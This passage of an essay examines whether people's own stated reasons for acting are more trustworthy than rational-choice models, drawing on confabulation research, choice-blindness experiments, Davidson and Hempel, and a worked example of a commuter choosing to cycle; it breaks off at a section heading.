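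Keeling's explanation is that we feel obliged to know why we hold our attitudes. If you say you prefer a branded yogurt to the supermarket's own, I expect you to tell me something about the flavour. I would think something was wrong if you said the advertising made it look like what sophisticated people eat, even if that were true. She proposes that people want to have met this obligation, and that when they have no reason to report, this desire leads them to deceive themselves into believing they had one.

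The main rival view, inferentialism, is that we work out our own reasons the same way we work out other people's, but with more evidence. On this view, people who make up reasons have drawn a bad inference. Keeling replies that this leaves it unclear why we would be so much readier to credit ourselves with reasons than to credit others. Our extra evidence often counts against our having had a reason, since a shopper may remember no deliberation and notice that the stockings look the same.

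Keeling thinks that if nearly everyone believes they have this obligation, the simplest explanation is that they do have it. This fits a view on which we know our reasons by making up our minds. Someone who looks up the capital of Nicaragua and concludes that it is Managua knows that she believes this because of what she read. She doesn't have to study herself to find out. *Confabulation and rational obligations for self-knowledge* is about attitudes, but Keeling's thesis, *Knowing our Reasons* (2018), argues that we have the same kind of access to our reasons for acting.

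The strongest objection is that the desire she describes would make people's reports less trustworthy. Diners expect a waiter to know what is in the soup. That expectation is some evidence that waiters usually do know, but it also gives a waiter who doesn't know a motive to guess. If he answers confidently, the diner can't tell whether he has asked the chef. Similarly, if people feel obliged to know their reasons, they will give reasons whether or not they know the real ones. Keeling concedes that self-knowledge may be no more reliable than our knowledge of others. She says reliability is the least important part of the special access she defends, but it is the part that matters most to someone deciding whether to believe the commuter.

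### Thinking aloud

Whether people report their reasons or guess at them may depend on what we ask and when. Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon argued in *Verbal Reports as Data* (1980) that people can accurately report the information they are attending to, because it is still in short-term memory. To answer questions about anything else, they have to search their memory or draw an inference.

Someone multiplying 17 by 6 in her head and talking as she does it might say "sixty, forty-two, a hundred and two". These are the numbers she is using, and saying them aloud takes little extra thought. If we ask her a moment later how she did it, she can probably still remember. But if we ask why she started with the tens, she may never have thought about it. She might then work out a plausible reason, such as that it's easier that way, just as a stranger could.

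Ericsson and Simon therefore recommended asking a participant to say whatever passes through her mind while she works on a problem, and telling her not to explain or justify it. She first practises on something simple, such as mental arithmetic. If she falls silent, the experimenter only reminds her to keep talking. The researchers then compare a transcript of what she said with the steps that different ways of solving the problem would require. In the guessing game with Xs and Os, for example, this could show whether a player who guessed O had been following a pattern.

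One worry is that talking changes how people think. In *Do Procedures for Verbal Reporting of Thinking Have to Be Reactive?*, Fox, Ericsson and Best (2011) combined 94 studies, with nearly 3,500 participants, that compared people who talked while doing a task with people who did it in silence. Thinking aloud made almost no difference to how well people did. Its average correlation with performance was −0.03, statistically indistinguishable from zero. But people who were asked to describe or explain their thoughts did better than those who worked in silence. Both kinds of talking tended to slow people down.

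Asking someone to explain herself while she acts can change what she does, and the reasons she gives may not be the ones she would otherwise have acted on. Thinking aloud seems to avoid this problem, judging by performance, but that doesn't prove people mention everything that affects them. Professor Moody could think aloud through a pile of essays without mentioning his mood, because he isn't attending to it.

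If the commuter had thought aloud on the morning the charge went up, we might have heard her say "nine pounds, that's ridiculous" as she reached for her bicycle helmet. That would be much better evidence of her reason than what she tells a friend a month later. By then she may cycle out of habit, without thinking about her health or the parking, so she has to remember that first morning or guess.

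### What Mises thought about motives

Mises built his theory, praxeology, on the axiom that human action is purposeful, and left the study of how people decide to psychology. In *Human Action* (1949), he wrote that the nature of an action is the same whether it comes from clear deliberation or from forgotten memories and suppressed desires. His American follower Murray Rothbard also left to psychology the question of why people adopt their ends.

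Both men thought that we each know from our own experience what it is to act for a purpose. People may mistake this reliance on introspection for a defense of stated reasons, but the commuter can know what it is to act for a purpose and still be wrong about which purpose she had.

Mises assigned the study of particular motives to history and to a kind of everyday psychology, which he called thymology in *Theory and History* (1957). A historian uses what he knows about people's values and ideas to judge why someone acted and how much each consideration counted. Mises thought this kind of understanding could never be certain, and that competent historians could disagree about it. They might use the agent's own statement as evidence, but they can't learn from praxeology how much to trust it.

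Mises also thought that all human action is rational, but he meant only that people act to achieve something, so his view doesn't support the rational-choice model. He said that doctors who had treated cancer a hundred years earlier with methods that later doctors rejected were badly informed but not irrational, because they were doing their best. By this standard, Ruth acts rationally whether she votes when it costs her $5, votes when it costs her $12, or stays at home. The commuter is rational whether she cycles for her health or to save £9, so her being rational in Mises's sense doesn't show which of the two moved her.

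## The case that neither can be trusted

The commuter may be no better able than her friend to work out which reason led her to cycle. Both know that she cycled, that cycling keeps people fit and that parking now costs £9. Perhaps she answers his question by picking whichever of these facts seems most likely to make someone cycle. If so, her stated reason is the same kind of guess as his. Some psychologists think that many stated reasons are guesses like this, and that actions often have causes that appear in neither the agent's explanation nor a rational-choice model.

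The psychologist Daryl Bem set out a modest version of the first idea in *Self-Perception Theory* (1972). He thought that when someone's inner states are "weak, ambiguous, or uninterpretable", she infers her attitudes as an outside observer would, from what she does and what might have made her do it. If we ask a man with no strong feelings about jazz whether he likes it, he may recall that he went to three jazz concerts last year by choice and conclude that he must like it. Bem's theory allows that someone who strongly dislikes jazz can know this without inferring it from his behavior.

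### Theories about why people do things

In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) proposed that people have little or no direct access to the mental processes behind their judgments and choices. On their view, we explain what we did by applying a theory about what makes people do that sort of thing, often one picked up from our culture, rather than by looking back at what went on in our minds.

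Nisbett and Wilson give the example of a man who says he enjoyed a party because he liked the people there. They suspect that he asked himself why people in general enjoy parties, came up with the obvious answer, and then needed only to check that the guests weren't people he strongly disliked. He does know things that an observer may not, such as what he was paying attention to and what he intended, but he uses them as evidence for a guess about why he enjoyed the party.

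Such guesses can be right. If a stranger hits a man, the man will say he dislikes the stranger because of the blow, and nobody would doubt it. According to Nisbett and Wilson, people explain themselves accurately when the real cause is easy to notice and plausible, and there are few other plausible causes. The commuter's case doesn't meet the last condition, because her health and the parking charge are both plausible reasons to cycle.

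Nisbett and Wilson tested their view with a series of small experiments. In one, 81 students memorised pairs of words and later named the first thing that came to mind in various categories. The researchers chose some pairs to prompt particular answers. They expected "ocean-moon", for example, to make students more likely to name Tide as a detergent. On average the prompts doubled the share of students who gave the expected answer, from 10% to 20%. Nearly all the students could recall nearly all the pairs, but almost never mentioned them when explaining their answers. They said that Tide was the best-known detergent, their mothers used it, or they liked the box. The word pairs would have been missing from a rational-choice model too, since saying "Tide" served the students' goals no better than naming another detergent.

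People also blamed things that had made no difference. Nisbett and Wilson showed students a short documentary while someone ran a power saw in the corridor. These students rated the film about as highly as students who watched it without the noise, but 55% of them said the noise had lowered at least one of their ratings. Their explanation was plausible, since noise can easily spoil a film.

Their review also covers Bibb Latané and John Darley's finding that people are less likely to help someone in distress when there are other witnesses. Latané and Darley asked participants in every way they could think of whether the other people had influenced them, and the participants always denied it.

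It isn't clear that the model also fails here. Suppose a woman hears what sounds like a seizure in the next room. She values the victim's getting help at £100 and puts the cost of going herself at £30. If nobody else can hear, she should go. If she thinks there is already an 80% chance that another witness will go, her going adds only a 20% chance of help. That is worth £20, less than the cost of going, so the model predicts that she'll stay. A rational-choice model could thus identify the influence that the witnesses denied. But her behaviour would be the same if she stayed because she was embarrassed to move first, or because the others looked calm and she took that to mean nothing was wrong.

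Nisbett and Wilson admitted that their own predictions about what would influence participants were no better than the participants' reports, which counts against trusting outsiders as well. They had designed the experiments, knew exactly what varied in them, and had deliberately picked situations in which they expected people to be wrong about what influenced them. Yet most of the factors they expected to have an effect had none, and many that they expected to have no effect did.

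### Four pairs of stockings

Their most famous experiment used four identical pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row. Posing as consumer researchers, they asked 52 passers-by which pair was the best quality and why.

The shoppers strongly favoured the pairs on the right. Nakajima, Kurokawa and Masutani's *Right-side Bias in Choosing an Item from Identical Objects* gives the shares, from left to right, as 12%, 17%, 31% and 40%. With 52 shoppers, that is about 6, 9, 16 and 21 people. None of them mentioned position when explaining their choice. When the interviewer asked directly whether position could have mattered, virtually all of them said no, usually with a worried look that suggested they thought they had misunderstood the question or were talking to a madman.

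A rational-choice model does no better here than it did with Joan's identical detergents. At most, it can include a shopper's belief that one pair had a finer knit, but it can't explain why she believed this of that pair and not of the three identical ones.

Eliot Smith and Frederick Miller published the best-known reply, *Limits on Perception of Cognitive Processes* (1978), a year later. They objected that Nisbett and Wilson had defined causes in a way that guaranteed people couldn't know about them. The experimenters found each effect by comparing groups, but each participant took part only once and had nothing to compare her answer with.

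Suppose that in the word experiment, 20 of 100 students who learn "ocean-moon" name Tide, compared with 10 of 100 students who never saw the words. About half of those 20 would then have named Tide anyway. If all 20 say they named it because they like the box, up to 10 may be right, but neither they nor the experimenters can tell which ones. Nisbett and Wilson conceded that the factor they manipulated was often only one of several causes, so participants may often have been right to say something else mattered more.

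When Nisbett and Wilson asked the students directly about the word pairs, about a third said the pairs had probably affected them. For each target word, Nisbett and Wilson divided the number of students who claimed an effect by their estimate of the number who had been affected. The ratio ranged from zero for some words to 244% for another, so even in total, the students' claims didn't match the estimated effects. But some students may have known what had prompted them while others were guessing.

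The same problem arises with the stockings. If position had made no difference, we'd expect about 13 shoppers to choose each pair. The two right-hand pairs attracted 8 and 3 more than that, so position could account for as few as 11 of the 52 choices. The other 41 shoppers might have been right to deny that it influenced them, but any who praised the knit of one pair over the others would still have been wrong about the stockings.

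The question itself may have created some of the mistakes. Someone asked to pick the best of four pairs will naturally assume that one is better. If she sees no difference, she may pick one anyway and then feel obliged to justify it. Nisbett and Wilson acknowledged that the shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking foolish. Adair and Spinner (1981), in *Subjects' Access to Cognitive Processes*, argued more generally that the data don't hold up when analyzed for demand characteristics, the cues in an experiment that lead participants to behave as they think the experimenter wants.

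*Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that sceptics have confused the process of deciding with the causes of that process. A shopper might accurately report that she felt each pair of stockings in turn and chose the one that seemed smoothest, without knowing why it seemed smoothest. This is close to Sandis's reply that a factor can influence someone's choice without being her reason for it. If we accept this, the position of the stockings isn't an operative reason that the shoppers failed to report. But moving the stockings would still change what shoppers buy more than improving the knit would.

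The effect of position also varies a lot between studies. Nicholas Christenfeld found that when Californian supermarkets displayed a product in three rows, shoppers took 52% of the items from the middle row. Nakajima and colleagues found a preference for the right in Japanese supermarkets, but it was much weaker than among the shoppers choosing stockings. When a product filled four rows, the supermarket shoppers took 29% of the items from the rightmost row and 21% from the leftmost.

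Nakajima and colleagues think the explanation may be which hand people use. In an earlier experiment, Nakajima and two other colleagues had students pick items in a mock shop while wearing a blood-pressure cuff, supposedly for monitoring. The researchers chose which arm to put the cuff on to steer each student towards using a particular hand, without telling them. Students who used their right hand took 62% of their items from the rightmost row, and those who used their left took 63% from the leftmost. The researchers had told the students to take six of the eight kinds of product on the shelves, and a student may have had a reason for including scissors among her six. But she had no reason to take one pair of scissors over the identical pair beside it, even though she could probably have given one if asked.

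### Switched photographs

*Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2005) describes an experiment that avoids some of these objections, because the experimenters knew what each individual had chosen. Participants looked at pairs of photographs of women's faces and pointed to the more attractive one. The experimenter then laid both photographs face down and slid the chosen one across the table for the participant to pick up and explain the choice. On some trials, he used a card trick to hand over the rejected photograph instead.

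Participants noticed the switch at the time on only about 13% of these trials. Including trials where they said afterwards that they had suspected something, the figure was at most about a quarter. On the rest, they gave reasons for choosing a face they hadn't chosen. One man said he liked earrings, although the woman he had pointed to wasn't wearing any. The researchers called the effect choice blindness.

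They also compared these explanations with those people gave for faces they really had chosen, and found no differences in emotional engagement, detail or confidence. Petter Johansson told the BPS Research Digest that interviews afterwards confirmed that participants weren't simply afraid to mention that something odd was going on. *How Something Can Be Said About Telling More Than We Can Know* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2006) presented the method as a way to return to Nisbett and Wilson's question, since nobody had built a research programme on it in the intervening decades.

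The result shows that people can explain a choice they never made readily, in detail and with conviction. If the commuter tells her friend about her health in the same way, she may be remembering why she cycled, but her friend can't tell from how the explanation sounds. A historian has the same difficulty with a politician's vivid account of why he resigned.

The man with the photograph might still have been right about a choice he had really made. The experimenter misled him about which face he had chosen, and he explained the choice he thought was his. Suppose a waiter brings you the wrong curry and you don't notice. If you say you ordered it for the coconut, you are wrong about your order, but coconut may still be one of the reasons you order curries. Some participants even gave reasons that fitted only the face they first chose, which suggests that at least a trace of the original choice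 remained.

Choosing between two strangers' faces is also quick and has no consequences. Someone who had spent a month deciding between two jobs would notice if her contract named the wrong employer. She might still misremember why she took the job, but we can't learn how often that happens from people who didn't notice a switched photograph.

### Giving people a goal

In the stocking and photograph studies, people explained choices that they had little or no reason to make. Bar-Anan, Wilson and Hassin (2010), in *Inaccurate self-knowledge formation as a result of automatic behavior*, looked for cases where people acted for one purpose but credited another. They used goal priming, in which experimenters expose people to words or stories connected with a goal to make them pursue it without realising.

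In the first two studies, male students read a short story about an evening in a pub. In one version a man walks a woman home and asks to come in, and in the other he watches people dance. Each student then learned that he would choose between two online tutors, Jessica and Jason. One would teach ways to improve attention and the other how to prevent common illnesses, and the researchers varied who taught which. Before he could choose, the researchers faked a computer crash. This let students form a preference without announcing it, so they had less need to hide an embarrassing motive when they rated the topics.

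The students who had read about Nicole's doorstep preferred Jessica's session more strongly than the others did. On a scale from 1 to 8, their average preference was 5.83 in the first study, compared with 4.77 for the others. They also rated Jessica's topic, whichever it was, as more interesting than the other students did. When asked to explain their preference in their own words, 96% of all the students in the first study and 98% in the second mentioned only the topic.

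Earlier participants may still have been embarrassed to admit their goal, so the third study used a hidden goal that would reflect well on them. Students did a word-search puzzle, which for half of them contained words such as "donate" and "generous". They then chose between two word games, one offering a chance to help the researchers and the other a chance to compete with past players. Of those who had seen the helpful words, 61% chose the helpful game, compared with 38% of the rest. None said they had chosen it in order to help. Those who had seen the helpful words reported a stronger liking for whichever type of game offered the chance to help.

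These students may have been partly right. Bar-Anan and colleagues accept that the topics affected some people's choice of tutor, but say the students overstated that influence. The fourth study was meant to rule out the possibility that the stated reason was partly right. Students who had read about someone trying to earn money picked one of two trivia games, one of which had banknotes in its picture. They learned that one game was "pretty challenging" and the other "fairly easy" only after they had chosen, so the difficulty can't have influenced them. Bar-Anan and colleagues report that students still explained their choice by how much they liked a challenge, and that this mistaken view of themselves affected what they chose next.

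If these results are sound, they count more against stated reasons than against the model. An observer who knew that a student wanted to meet women could have guessed why he leaned towards Jessica. But the observer would have needed to know how strongly the student wanted this at that moment, and asking wouldn't have told him, because students who had read the romantic story reported no more interest in finding a partner than the others did.

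But the results may not be sound. In each of the first three studies, the prime's effect on people's choices was close to the conventional 5% threshold for statistical significance, so even together they are fairly weak evidence. Later research on goal priming has also had mixed results. Christine Harris and colleagues (2013), in *Two Failures to Replicate High-Performance-Goal Priming Effects*, repeated two well-known experiments in which words about achievement had seemed to make people perform better, and found no effect in either. Evan Weingarten and colleagues (2016), in *From Primed Concepts to Action*, combined many experiments that exposed people to words and measured what they did, and found a small average effect that was larger when people valued the goal in question. An average over published studies can overstate the effect, because experiments that find nothing are less likely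 to be published. Priming may sometimes work, but it would be unwise to rely much on these four studies.

### Reasons built after the act

Cushman (2020) argues in *Rationalization is rational* that people benefit from inventing reasons for their actions and believing them. A rational agent works out what to do from her beliefs and desires. Someone who rationalises starts from what she did, works out which beliefs and desires would have made it rational, and then adopts them. In Cushman's example, a rational man shoots because he believes that someone is threatening his life, whereas a rationalising man shoots first and then concludes that his life was in danger.

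Rationalisation, in which people infer their beliefs and desires from what they did, seems likely to compound mistakes. If you want a cookie, know that the cookies are in the kitchen, and absent-mindedly walk to the living room, it would be silly to conclude that you never wanted one. Cushman agrees that rationalisation would be harmful if every act came either from sound reasoning or from error. But people also act from instinct, habit and social custom, which often serve them well. A baby pulls back from a high ledge by instinct, without believing that heights are dangerous. Cushman would call it a useful fiction if she then inferred that belief from her action, because she would be wrong about why she pulled back but would have learned something true about heights.

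People adopt the desires they have made up, so their goals after an act may differ from the goals they had before it. Tali Sharot and colleagues tricked people into thinking they had made a subliminal choice between two holiday destinations, such as Greece and Thailand. Those who thought they had chosen Greece came to like it more. People may not notice such a change. Bem and Keith McConnell got people to write essays against their own opinions under conditions that led many of them to change their minds. When the researchers asked what they had thought a week earlier, those who had changed their minds gave their new opinions.

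This is a problem for an observer who wants to start from known goals. If he asks the commuter, after she has taken up cycling, what her health is worth to her, she may say £6 a day when she would have said £2 the week before. At £6, cycling is a better choice than driving even with parking at £2. The model will then confirm that she cycles for her health, because her explanation has changed the figures he put into it.

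Audun Dahl and Talia Waltzer make a strong objection in *Rationalization is rare, reasoning is pervasive* (2020), a commentary published alongside Cushman's article. They argue that the evidence for rationalisation comes from choices between comparable options, and that elsewhere people mostly do reason their way to what they do. The experiments on stockings and holidays fit this description. A shopper facing four identical pairs has to pick one somehow, so it isn't surprising that she can't give a good explanation of how she did it. Nobody has shown that she would have as much trouble explaining why she bought stockings and not a hat.

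Their objection limits how much we should distrust people, but it leaves some doubt about the commuter's account. Her options weren't close, since parking had become much more expensive than the alternatives. But two of her goals favoured cycling, and she may never have had to decide which of them was enough to change her mind. She could be right that she had good reason to cycle and still have to guess which reason led her to do it.

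Cushman compares rationalisation to inverse planning, a way of inferring someone's beliefs and desires from what she does by asking which of them would have made that action likely. By Bayes' rule, the odds that the commuter should give to one explanation over the other are

P(health | cycled) / P(charge | cycled) = [P(cycled | health) / P(cycled | charge)] × [P(health) / P(charge)].

"Health" and "charge" stand for the two explanations of why she cycled. If she was equally likely to cycle under either, the first ratio on the right is 1, and her cycling is no evidence for one over the other. She will still favor whichever explanation she already found more believable. Someone who likes to think of herself as a healthy person will probably say health.

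When she does this, her stated reason is itself a rational-choice model, applied to herself. It may even be a worse model than her friend could build. He might remember that she drove until the charge went up, which counts against health as the explanation. She knows this too, but she already has an answer, so she has no particular reason to think about it.

If she had said that she cycled because of the parking charge, her answer would have matched her friend's calculation. But the match would have given him hardly any new evidence if she had reached her answer by the same calculation. Both of them could be wrong. Perhaps she saw her neighbour wheeling out a bicycle that first morning and did the same. Her explanation that she cycles for her health may become true later even if it was false when she gave it, because believing it may lead her to start cycling for that reason.

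## Whether serving a goal shows why the act was done

Cycling would have saved the commuter the parking charge and kept her fit even if she had cycled only to copy her neighbour. She would then have had two good reasons to cycle without acting on either. Davidson (2001) points out, in a 1963 paper reprinted in *Essays on Actions and Events*, that someone can have a reason for an act and perform it without acting for that reason.

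Suppose Colin joins a running club. He wants to lose weight and believes that running will help, but he joined because his boss is a member and he hopes for a promotion. An observer who knows Colin's goals can correctly work out that running serves his wish to lose weight, but she would be wrong to conclude that he joined for that reason. Knowing that he also wants a promotion gives her a second possible explanation, but doesn't tell her which one is correct.

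Colin's own account has the same problem. If he says he joined to lose weight, he may well be sincere, since he really has the desire and belief he cites, but he could still be wrong about whether they made him join. Davidson imagines someone who poisons Charles, wanting both to save him pain and to have him out of the way. The poisoner may be wrong about which motive made him do it, especially if he would rather believe it was one than the other.

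Davidson proposed that the reason someone acted on is the one that caused him to act. Many philosophers in 1963 thought that reasons couldn't be causes, and *Reasons, actions, and the will* gives Davidson most of the credit for overturning that view. According to Speaks (2004), *Davidson's "Actions, Reasons, and Causes"*, Davidson's main argument is that there is no real alternative. If the "because" in "he ran because he wanted to lose weight" isn't causal, someone needs to explain what it is.

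The causal view is hard to reconcile with Anscombe's claim that we know our own reasons without observation, since we usually need evidence to learn what caused something. Davidson replied that we can be certain a rock broke a window without knowing a law that predicts which blows break windows, so we don't always learn about causes by generalising from many cases. But in that example we saw the rock hit the window. Speaks objects that Davidson hasn't explained how anyone could know a cause without observing it.

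### Dray and Hempel

William Dray thought in *Laws and Explanation in History* (1957) that historians explain an act by reconstructing the agent's calculation. They show that the act would have been the thing to do if the situation had been as the agent saw it.

Bismarck's editing of the Ems telegram is a good test case. In 1870 a French emissary asked King William of Prussia to promise that a prince of his family, who had just given up his candidacy for the Spanish throne, would never renew it. The king declined, telegraphed an account of the meeting to Bismarck and let him decide whether to publish it. Bismarck wanted a war with France and expected the French to start one if they felt insulted. He cut the text so that the king seemed to have snubbed the emissary, and France mobilised. Given what Bismarck wanted and believed, publishing the shortened telegram was the rational choice.

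Carl Hempel, in *Aspects of Scientific Explanation* (1965), objected that this shows only that it would have been rational for Bismarck to edit the telegram. It gives us no grounds for thinking that he did. People often fail to do the rational thing, so Hempel added a premise about the agent:

1. Bismarck was in a situation of type C.
2. Bismarck was a rational agent.
3. In a situation of type C, any rational agent will do X.
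4. Therefore, Bismarck did X.

The third premise describes how rational agents behave, whereas Dray's principle recommends what to do. *Dray on Rational Explanation* (1966) sets an earlier version of Hempel's argument beside Dray's. That version has the weaker premise that a rational agent will *probably* do X.

A defender of Dray could answer that historians don't need an argument that Bismarck edited the telegram. They already know he did, and they want to understand the act. This seems fair, but it doesn't help with Davidson's problem. Hempel quotes the philosopher John Passmore's remark that a good reason can justify what we did without having influenced us at all.

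Hempel's extra premise doesn't solve the problem either. In his memoirs, Bismarck gave several reasons for wanting the war. He thought that backing down would cost Prussia its honour, and he hoped that fighting France together would draw the German states closer. A rational agent with either goal alone might have edited the telegram, and Hempel's argument leads to the same conclusion in both cases. It can therefore give us grounds to expect the act without showing which reason Bismarck acted on.

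The premise that an agent is rational is also hard to test. Bismarck must have considered other ways of cutting the text, and he may have thought of informing only the Prussian embassies. We might infer that he expected these alternatives to work less well, because otherwise he would have chosen one. Hempel noticed that this inference assumes Bismarck was rational, so we can't use its conclusion as evidence that he was. Hempel still thought the premise could be false. An agent may overlook something he knows, forget part of what he wants, or make a mistake in reasoning, and we can sometimes find independent evidence that he did.

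In a later essay on Hempel, Davidson argued that the assumption of rationality explains very little. If President Ford compromised on an energy bill to win over voters, we learn a good deal about what to expect from Ford but almost nothing about what to expect from people in general. Davidson also guessed that people act on a tiny share of the reasons they have, and gave the example that far more people want to commit adultery than do. This is a weaker objection to a rational-choice model than it may seem, because the model predicts actions from all of an agent's goals weighed together, and most people tempted by adultery also have strong reasons against it. But if Davidson is right about Ford, a historian should learn more about Bismarck to find out which of his reasons he acted on.

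### Causing the act in the right way

Even finding the desire that caused an act may not be enough to show why it was done. Davidson describes a man who wants to break a pot and believes he can do it by stamping on the floor. His stamping doesn't affect the pot, but the noise makes a bystander swear. The man takes offence, swings round and knocks the pot over, breaking it. His wish to break the pot caused him to break it, yet he did so by accident. The case of the climber who loosened his grip because the thought of doing so unnerved him is similar, but there the chain of causes went wrong in his own mind.

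Davidson concluded that a reason must cause an act in the right way, but he despaired of defining the right way. We can usually recognise the wrong way when we have a full account of how the act came about, but an observer who knows only someone's goals and what she did doesn't have that account.

In *The Nature and Scope of Rational-Choice Explanation* (1985), the Norwegian social theorist Jon Elster required that, in any rational-choice explanation, the agent's beliefs and desires must have caused the act in the right way. The act must also be the best way for her to satisfy her desires given her beliefs. Those beliefs must be the best she could form on her evidence, and the evidence must have caused them in the right way. She must have collected a sensible amount of evidence given what she wanted, and her beliefs and desires must be free of contradictions.

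An economist who works out that cycling is the commuter's best option has checked only the first of these conditions. If the commuter copied her neighbour, she might meet every condition except that her beliefs and desires caused her to cycle.

An act that fails Elster's conditions may still be explainable in another way. Grüne-Yanoff (2008), in *Action Explanations Are Not Inherently Normative*, discusses a study of breastfeeding in southern German villages in the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries. Between neighbouring regions, the percentage of mothers who never breastfed varied by up to 30 per cent, and more babies died where fewer mothers breastfed. The mothers presumably wanted their babies to live. Grüne-Yanoff thinks that those who didn't breastfeed were following the other women in their village, although they could have learned from nearby villages that not breastfeeding was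 dangerous.

The mothers may have believed that the local custom was best for their babies, since a difference in death rates is hard to notice without statistics. A defender of the rational-choice model could cite that belief, but a mother who held it only because everyone around her did, and ignored good evidence against it, would still fail Elster's conditions. Her own explanation ("that's how we do it here") would be closer to the truth than saying she had calculated what was best for the child.

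### Explaining and predicting

Friedman's billiard player doesn't do the calculations that predict his shots. Hempel discusses a stricter example, an experiment in which Davidson, Patrick Suppes and Sidney Siegel asked people to choose between bets for small sums on events such as the roll of a die. The choices fitted the hypothesis that people maximise expected utility quite well. Expected utility is the sum of each outcome's value multiplied by its probability. But the researchers had to infer the values and probabilities from the choices. Someone might know that a bet offers an even chance and still choose as if the chance were slightly lower. The subjects were generally unaware of the inferred numbers, so they can't have taken them into account.

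The best argument that an as-if model can explain an act is that scientists accept similar explanations elsewhere. Hempel compares a rational agent to an ideal gas. No real gas obeys the ideal gas law exactly, but the law still helps us explain why the pressure in a tyre rises on a hot day. A council may likewise use an as-if model of commuters to explain why its car park emptied after the charge went up, without knowing what each driver was thinking. The council can also use the model to work out what would fill the car park again, which it couldn't do with a bare forecast.

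The argument that an as-if model only predicts actions, and doesn't explain them, is strongest when we ask about one person. Suppose one driver leaves her car at home because she has compared the costs, and another because she copies a neighbour who always compares them correctly. A single as-if model will predict both drivers' choices perfectly, but we can't learn from it which of them was thinking about money. Hempel raised a related objection to Dray's view that we can explain even a snap decision by constructing the calculation the agent would have made if he had had time. Hempel called this explanation "simply fictitious" because the agent made no such calculation.

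He preferred to explain many quick decisions by how the agent learned to make them. A driver in heavy traffic brakes out of habit, without thinking, but as a learner he had to think about when to brake. On this account, his earlier reasoning explains the habit, and the habit explains why he brakes. That seems better than inventing a calculation, though it requires us to know something about the driver's history.

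So an as-if model can explain a pattern in people's behavior without identifying the reasons they acted on. Davidson came to doubt that his experiments had tested even the theory's predictions, because when a subject's choices didn't fit the theory, the researchers could always suppose that she had seen the options differently from how they had described them.

An observer may sometimes be able to identify an agent's reason, though, when the agent can't. Butterfill (2001), in *Two Kinds of Purposive Action*, distinguishes acts that happen because they are in fact reasonable from acts that people do because they find them reasonable. Someone who sees the last bus about to leave may start running before she has thought about why. Running might get her to the stop in time, or the driver might see her and wait. Butterfill thinks one of these may be the reason she ran, in the sense that she wouldn't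 have run without it, even if she was aware only of dismay at the thought of missing the bus.

### The counterfactual test

This suggests that we can choose between candidate reasons by asking, or finding out by experiment, whether the agent would have acted differently if a given consideration had been absent. If the woman would still have run even if a wall had hidden her from the driver, she wasn't relying on him to wait.

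The test also works on Butterfill's example of Ashwin, who buys lilies to cheer Sarah up. He may buy them because she likes lilies, or because she likes being given flowers. Suppose the shop sells no other flowers, and he learns that she doesn't much care for lilies but would still enjoy getting a bunch. If he buys them anyway, her taste for lilies can't have been essential, but if he leaves with nothing, it probably was.

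But the test can miss an operative reason when the agent has more than one. Hempel describes a copper rod that lengthens while it is under stress and getting hotter. Either the heat or the stress alone would have lengthened it, so removing just one wouldn't have prevented the lengthening. Similarly, if Colin joined the running club both to lose weight and to impress his boss, and either motive would have been enough, he would still have joined without the other. The test would wrongly imply that he joined for neither reason. Hempel notes that we need both the heat and the stress to explain how *much* the rod lengthened. We might learn more about Colin in the same way, by asking how often he would turn up if his boss left the club.

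Things that weren't reasons can also pass the test. The commuter wouldn't have cycled if her bicycle had had no wheels, but the wheels weren't her reason for cycling. The climber wouldn't have loosened his grip if he hadn't wanted to be rid of the weight, but that desire wasn't his reason, because he didn't let go for any reason. Passing the test shows that something made a difference to what the agent did. For it to be her operative reason, she must also have treated it as counting in favour of the act.

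No one can rerun the morning the commuter first cycled to see what she would have done if the parking charge had been different. Asking her relies again on her knowledge of herself. If we change the charge a year later and watch what she does, we learn why she cycles now, but she may have started for a different reason.

### What the commuter's friend was asking

The commuter values the extra half-hour that cycling or the shuttle takes at £5 a day, and the health benefit of cycling at £2. This is what each alternative is worth to her compared with driving:

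| | Cycling | Shuttle |
|---|---|---|
| Parking costs £2 | £2 − £5 + £2 = −£1 | £2 − £5 = −£3 |
| Parking costs £9 | £9 − £5 + £2 = £6 | £9 − £5 = £4 |
| Parking costs £9, and cycling has no health benefit | £9 − £5 = £4 | £9 − £5 = £4 |

If the charge had stayed at £2, she would have driven, because both alternatives would have been worse. The rise in the charge therefore explains why she left the car at home. The health benefit doesn't explain it, because she would have gained £4 by leaving the car at home even without that benefit.

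Once she has decided not to drive, the parking charge gives her no reason to prefer the bicycle to the shuttle, since she avoids the charge either way. The two also take the same amount of time. The only difference between them that matters to her is the £2 health benefit, so that benefit explains why she chose the bicycle.

Strictly, the counterfactual test doesn't give a definite answer here, because without the health benefit the two options tie and she might have cycled anyway. We can break the tie by supposing that the shuttle comes with a free coffee worth £1 to her, which raises the shuttle's value to £5. She would still cycle if it benefited her health, because cycling would then be worth £6, but she would take the shuttle if it didn't.

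So when her friend asks why she cycled, the right answer depends on which alternative he has in mind. She should mention the parking if he means "rather than drive" and her health if he means "rather than take the shuttle". The rational-choice model and her stated reason explain different choices, so both can be true even though they looked like rival explanations of one act. If her friend knows that she used to drive, though, he is probably asking about the car, and in that case "for my health" will mislead him even if she means it honestly.

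Bridges (2023), in *Beyond 'Rationalism'*, gives a similar example. A woman says she drove downtown to get a haircut. When a friend asks why she didn't take the train, she says the new timetable is too inconvenient. Her first answer gave the point of the trip, so it wasn't false or defective. Bridges argues that a reason can explain an act without showing that it was better than every alternative. If that is right, the commuter could also have truthfully said that she cycled to get to work, though her friend probably wouldn't have found that answer useful.

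These answers also depend on the figures. Suppose parking had risen only to £4. Cycling would then be worth £4 − £5 + £2 = £1 more than driving, and the shuttle £1 less. Without the health benefit, cycling would also be worth £1 less than driving, so she would have kept driving. At that price she would have needed both the higher charge and the health benefit to give up the car, so an answer that gave only one of them would be correct but incomplete.

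All of this assumes that she compared all three options on the things she cares about, as the model describes, and she may not have. Perhaps she had resolved that week to get fit and would have cycled even if parking had still cost £2, at a loss of £1 a day by her own values. Then her health explains why she left the car at home, and the model is wrong. Or perhaps she never thought of the shuttle and compared only driving and cycling. With parking at £9, she would then have chosen the bicycle with or without the health benefit. In that case the model is right that the parking charge made her stop driving, but wrong that she preferred the bicycle to the shuttle for her health, because she never compared the two.

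## How to weigh a stated reason against a model

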